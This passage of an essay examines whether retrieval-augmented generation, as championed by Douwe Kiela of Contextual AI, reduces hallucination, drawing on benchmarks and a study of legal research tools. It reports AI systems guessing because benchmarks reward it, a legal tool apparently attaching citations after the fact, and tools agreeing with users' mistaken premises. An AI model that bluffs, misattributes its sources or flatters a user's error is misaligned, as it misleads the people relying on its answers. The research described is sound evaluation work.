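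The argument that retrieval needs less computation than long context holds up better than the claim that it is more accurate. Contextual AI hid biographical facts in up to two million tokens of text and reported that RAG 2.0 answered more accurately than the long-context approach, with much less computation. But GPT-4 Turbo, the long-context model in that test, ran only up to 32,000 tokens, so most of the range had no long-context model to compare with. Models have also changed a great deal since 2024. By 2025, Kiela was telling Madrona that retrieval versus long context was a false choice, and that a good system should combine retrieval, fine-tuning and as long an input as possible.

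### Models that decide when to search

Kiela's idea of a good system had also changed. He told Madrona that the future of RAG was agents that decide when to search, an approach he called active retrieval.

Agents change the case for joint training because they write search queries in ordinary words and can therefore learn to work with a search engine that nobody retrains. This resembles the option in *Atlas* that needed less computation, which trained the question encoder and kept the document vectors fixed. Kiela noted in 2023 that a model can't update the parameters of a web search engine such as Bing, and that systems using one would need reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions.

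General models have become good at answering questions with a search tool. In another part of the FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same commercial tool, Brave Search, and 1,884 questions that usually take several steps to answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8% right, GPT-5 got 77.7%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.9%. Gemini 3 Pro also made slightly fewer searches per question than Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.4 against 3.6. Since the search tool was the same, the 20-point improvement between the two Gemini models came from the model. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 85.6%.

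A good match between model and search tool still seems to matter. In the earlier test on fast-changing knowledge, GPT-5.4 did far better with OpenAI's own search tool than with DDG or Tavily. OpenAI may have trained the model to use its own tool, which would support Kiela's view, or the tool may find better pages.

Building a system around a model can also help. *ReportBench* (2025) compared Gemini Deep Research, Google's product for writing long research reports, with its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Statements that cited a source matched it 72.9% of the time in the product's reports and 59.2% in the base model's. But the product wrote 96 cited statements per report, against fewer than seven for the base model, so each of its reports contained about 26 cited statements that didn't match their source, instead of about three. Its statements without citations were slightly less accurate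 than the base model's (92.2% against 96.1%). The comparison supports Kiela's advice to improve the system and not just the model, but the researchers could only infer from the outside that Google had optimised the product for research.

None of these tests includes a jointly trained system like RAG 2.0, and no public test seems to. On the open web, general models with an ordinary search tool now do well enough that joint training looks unnecessary for most users. Kiela's case is stronger for private collections, such as the circuit diagrams of Contextual AI's customer Qualcomm, where an off-the-shelf retriever was trained on little similar material. Public benchmarks hardly cover such collections.

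### The move to Google DeepMind

Reports differ on what Google paid in the May 2026 deal that took Kiela and his colleagues to Google DeepMind. Bloomberg Law reported roughly $100 million, while a source told Reuters the payment was $80 million to $90 million (Babu and Cai, *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says*). Either figure is close to the $100 million that Contextual AI had raised in its 2023 and 2024 funding rounds.

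The deal does not establish whether joint training produces more reliable answers than a strong general model with a search tool. Large technology companies often use such deals to hire a start-up's staff without buying the company, and Google could have wanted these researchers either way.

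## What errors remain when a model retrieves its sources?

A model that retrieves documents can still answer when they don't contain the answer, misread the ones that do, cite a page that doesn't support its claim, or repeat a mistake in the page. Kiela has replies to all of these problems. Training the generator to rely on its documents, and to indicate when they are insufficient, addresses some of the errors. His advice to choose good documents mostly makes the people who choose them responsible for preventing the rest.

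### The argument of principle

Critics of RAG mostly accept that it helps, but they object that retrieval only supplies evidence, and the same model still has to assess whether the evidence is enough and reason from it correctly. TechCrunch's *Why RAG won't solve generative AI's hallucination problem* (2024) argued that RAG made output easier to verify but could not prevent hallucination completely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, RAG is probably not going to rescue* (2024), called RAG "the latest hope" for an industry whose newest models still made things up. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024), objected, "GenAI models are not information retrieval systems. They are synthesizing systems".

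*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so developers who train for high scores are training it to guess. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average.

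They also derive a minimum error rate for a model fresh from its first stage of training, before developers refine its behaviour:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_iiv is how often the model, judging by its own probabilities, misclassifies a statement as valid or invalid when half the statements are valid and half are random errors. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is and is usually small at this stage. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday claims will produce errors about 20% of the time or more.

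Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search. But a model reading a page that gives a person's birthday can tell the right date from the wrong ones, so their formula no longer implies many errors. If the retriever misses the page, the model has only what it learned in training, which still rewards guessing. Even then, errors aren't inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make none.

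### When the documents don't contain the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguished between errors caused by inadequate documents and errors that models make with adequate ones. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a false document can still be sufficient.

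The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions by hand, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without, and tried them on five models from 2024.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
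| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

These models are long out of date, and with 52 questions the margin of error is up to about 13 points. The more lasting result is that different models need different fixes. Claude gave 21 wrong answers, 19 of them when the context was insufficient, so either a better retriever or abstaining more often could have prevented most of its errors. GPT-4o gave 16 wrong answers, half of them when the context was sufficient.

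Retrieval also made models less likely to abstain. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6% with them, while Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is welcome, because a model that has found the answer should give it. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any text at all makes a model more confident.

Kiela's reply is to train the generator to say "I don't know", which he described to VentureBeat as a very powerful feature for businesses. The Grounded Language Model's FACTS score doesn't show how well the model does this, since responses that evade the request fail that benchmark.

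Simple training to say "I don't know" can backfire. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a small Mistral model on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The training was light and erratic, so this is weak evidence that a more serious attempt would fail.

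Newer results are more encouraging. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for admitting uncertainty. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), simply instructing GPT-4o to abstain eliminated its unsupported answers, but also made it decline 10% of the questions it could have answered.

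So Kiela's reply seems to meet this objection, but it means losing some correct answers. On larger benchmarks, Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient context. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in others the model filled a gap from memory. A model trained Kiela's way should no longer give the correct answers that it filled in from memory. A bank might accept that loss, but someone using a general chatbot probably wouldn't.

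Operators can also adjust the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors without retraining the generator. Joren and colleagues used a small separate model to decide whether to release each answer, based on the generator's stated confidence and on whether the context looked sufficient. This raised the share of released answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. An operator can set the release threshold higher for medical questions than for casual ones, which is similar to the control over strictness that Kiela wanted.

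### When the model misreads what it finds

Legal research tools are a good place to look for errors that remain after retrieval, because they search large, professionally maintained collections. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its tool, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which also sells such tools, said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three of these tools between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not select the ones the tools got wrong, and graded the answers by hand. Some questions came from bar exam preparation, and others were about overturned cases or rested on a false premise. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

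Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but only because it refused to answer, or answered without citations, 62% of the time. Nearly half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. A system can therefore have a low error rate per question but a high error rate per answer, which matters for any system marketed on its ability to say "I don't know".

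All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The researchers chose difficult questions and did not present the hallucination rates as an estimate for everyday legal work.

In May 2024, the first version of the test compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and left out the Westlaw tool, which critics called unfair. Ask Practical Law AI searches how-to guides and templates. Thomson Reuters said it was not intended for general legal research and that the Westlaw tool was the right one for that work. According to LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024), the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times without success. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two.

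LexisNexis objected that the definition of hallucination was too broad and told LawNext that its own analysis had found a much lower rate. The company promised only that linked citations would lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues show that a citation can meet this standard and still be wrong. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

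The researchers also compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved to find out what went wrong. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had more than one cause.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
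| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw often found relevant material but misstated it. One answer credited a court with recognising players' intellectual property in the virtual world Second Life, when the source passage described an announcement by the company being sued. Another gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's decision about collateral for a fraudulent loan. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes.

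Training a generator to follow its documents closely should help with errors like the one about Second Life, since the passage made clear who was speaking. It helps less when two court opinions conflict, because which one governs depends on their dates and the hierarchy of courts, which the retrieved passages may not mention. Contextual AI also built a re-ranker, a model that reorders search results before the generator reads them. Kiela told Madrona that a re-ranker should ideally follow instructions, so a law firm could perhaps tell it to prefer binding and recent decisions. Nobody appears to have tested his company's system on questions like these.

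Kiela might also say that some legal questions are not RAG problems. His example of a RAG problem is a question about what Meta spent on research and development in a given quarter and how that compared with the year before. He excludes summarising a whole document and questions such as "What's in the data?", which call for information about the whole collection. Working out a legal rule from several opinions falls somewhere in between. The distinction is reasonable as advice on when to search, but a model given the whole document can still misreport it.

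LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the 2024 rates come from older versions of the products. But in April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's CoCounsel. One case can't show how common such errors are.

### When the citation doesn't support the claim

Citations that lead nowhere are fairly easy to catch. Software can check whether the document exists and ask for a new answer if it doesn't, as a note on the annotation site Hypothesis points out. The note cites a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* in which 99.3% of links from GPT-4o with retrieval worked, as did 96% of those from Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it, as GPT-5.2-thinking's links often did on HalluHard's research questions.

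A citation can also support a claim without being the reason the model made it, because the model may answer from its weights and then look for a matching page. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the tool might be adding citations after writing the text and leaving out any case that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, readers got no citation for the claims most likely to be false.

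Kiela told the Stanford CS25 students that attribution explains why a model says something, because it points to the document the model found. But a citation alone can't establish that the answer came from that document. Testing this requires changing the document and seeing whether the answer changes, as Lewis and colleagues did when they swapped one Wikipedia index for another. The difference may not matter to someone checking a single answer, provided the page supports it. But a company that corrects a document needs the answers to change too, and a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old one.

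Kiela's practical remedy is to test each deployment. Contextual AI's LMUnit lets people write "unit tests" in ordinary language, for example to check whether a response contains a particular fact or avoids a particular mistake. A model then judges whether the response passes. Kiela told Madrona that customers should write the tests themselves because they have the expertise. A law firm could require, for example, that every cited case still be good law in the client's state.

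Kiela also complained that many companies evaluate their systems with a spreadsheet of ten examples. Ten is too few, because a system that passes all ten could still fail about a quarter of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2%, a company would need to test about 150 representative questions with no failures.

LMUnit only partly meets the objection, because its judge is a language model and may miss ungrounded claims, as the FACTS judges did. Magesh and colleagues graded by hand because they did not trust AI tools to check themselves on legal authority. Also, testing before launch only measures the error rate. To reduce it, the company has to fix the problems the tests reveal, or run the tests on live answers and withhold those that fail.

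### When the source is wrong

A student at Kiela's Stanford CS25 lecture asked what would happen if the index contained false documents. Kiela replied that different users can choose different indexes to treat as true.

Retrieval works well when a document is itself the authority on the question. A company's current expense policy is whatever is in the policy document, provided someone keeps the index up to date. Retrieval also works for errors that somebody has already caught. The research tools Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant exclude retracted papers by default, according to Hypothesis. That kind of filter can't remove a paper whose mistakes nobody has noticed, and on the open web nobody vets the index at all.

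A deeper difficulty is that a genuine source can be out of date. When Magesh and colleagues asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI about the standard for reviewing abortion laws, it cited a real case that no court had overturned. But that case described the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and the tool presented the standard as current law. The case was accurate when it was decided, and lawyers have good reasons to keep it in the collection, but it was the wrong basis for an answer about the law in 2024.

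No choice of index can fix that, because the same document can be right for one question and wrong for another. A model that faithfully repeated the old standard wouldn't be hallucinating by Kiela's definition. His reply leaves the problem to the people who choose and label the sources, who may be better placed than the model to solve it but still have to do so.

### "No tolerance" and a "pipe dream"

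In 2025, Kiela told VentureBeat that a company with a RAG problem in a highly regulated industry has "no tolerance whatsoever for hallucination". The same year, he told Madrona that 100% accuracy was a "pipe dream", and that users should plan for the 2%, 3%, 5% or 10% of cases where a system might be wrong.

His definition of hallucination can reconcile the two statements. If every answer followed its documents, none would be a hallucination, even if 5% were false because the documents were out of date. A bank could then reject any ungrounded answer while still planning for some inaccurate ones.

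No system described so far meets that standard. The Grounded Language Model's 88% on FACTS means that about one response in eight failed a test of groundedness. Kiela told Madrona that his company had trained the model "not to hallucinate, or to hallucinate less", but the score fits only the second description. He also made the "pipe dream" remark while answering a question about hallucination, so he didn't strictly separate the two ideas. The statements are easier to reconcile if the first describes what customers want and the second describes what any supplier can deliver.

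Kiela argues for planning for errors because people make mistakes too, and regulated markets already have ways to limit the damage. That is sensible, but it depends on someone finding the errors. A system that is 98% accurate gives 200 wrong answers in every 10,000, and they look much like the correct ones. Checking is quick when the answer is a figure on a cited page. For the legal tools, Magesh and colleagues argue that lawyers must either verify every claim and citation by hand, which uses up much of the time saved, or accept a risk they can't measure.
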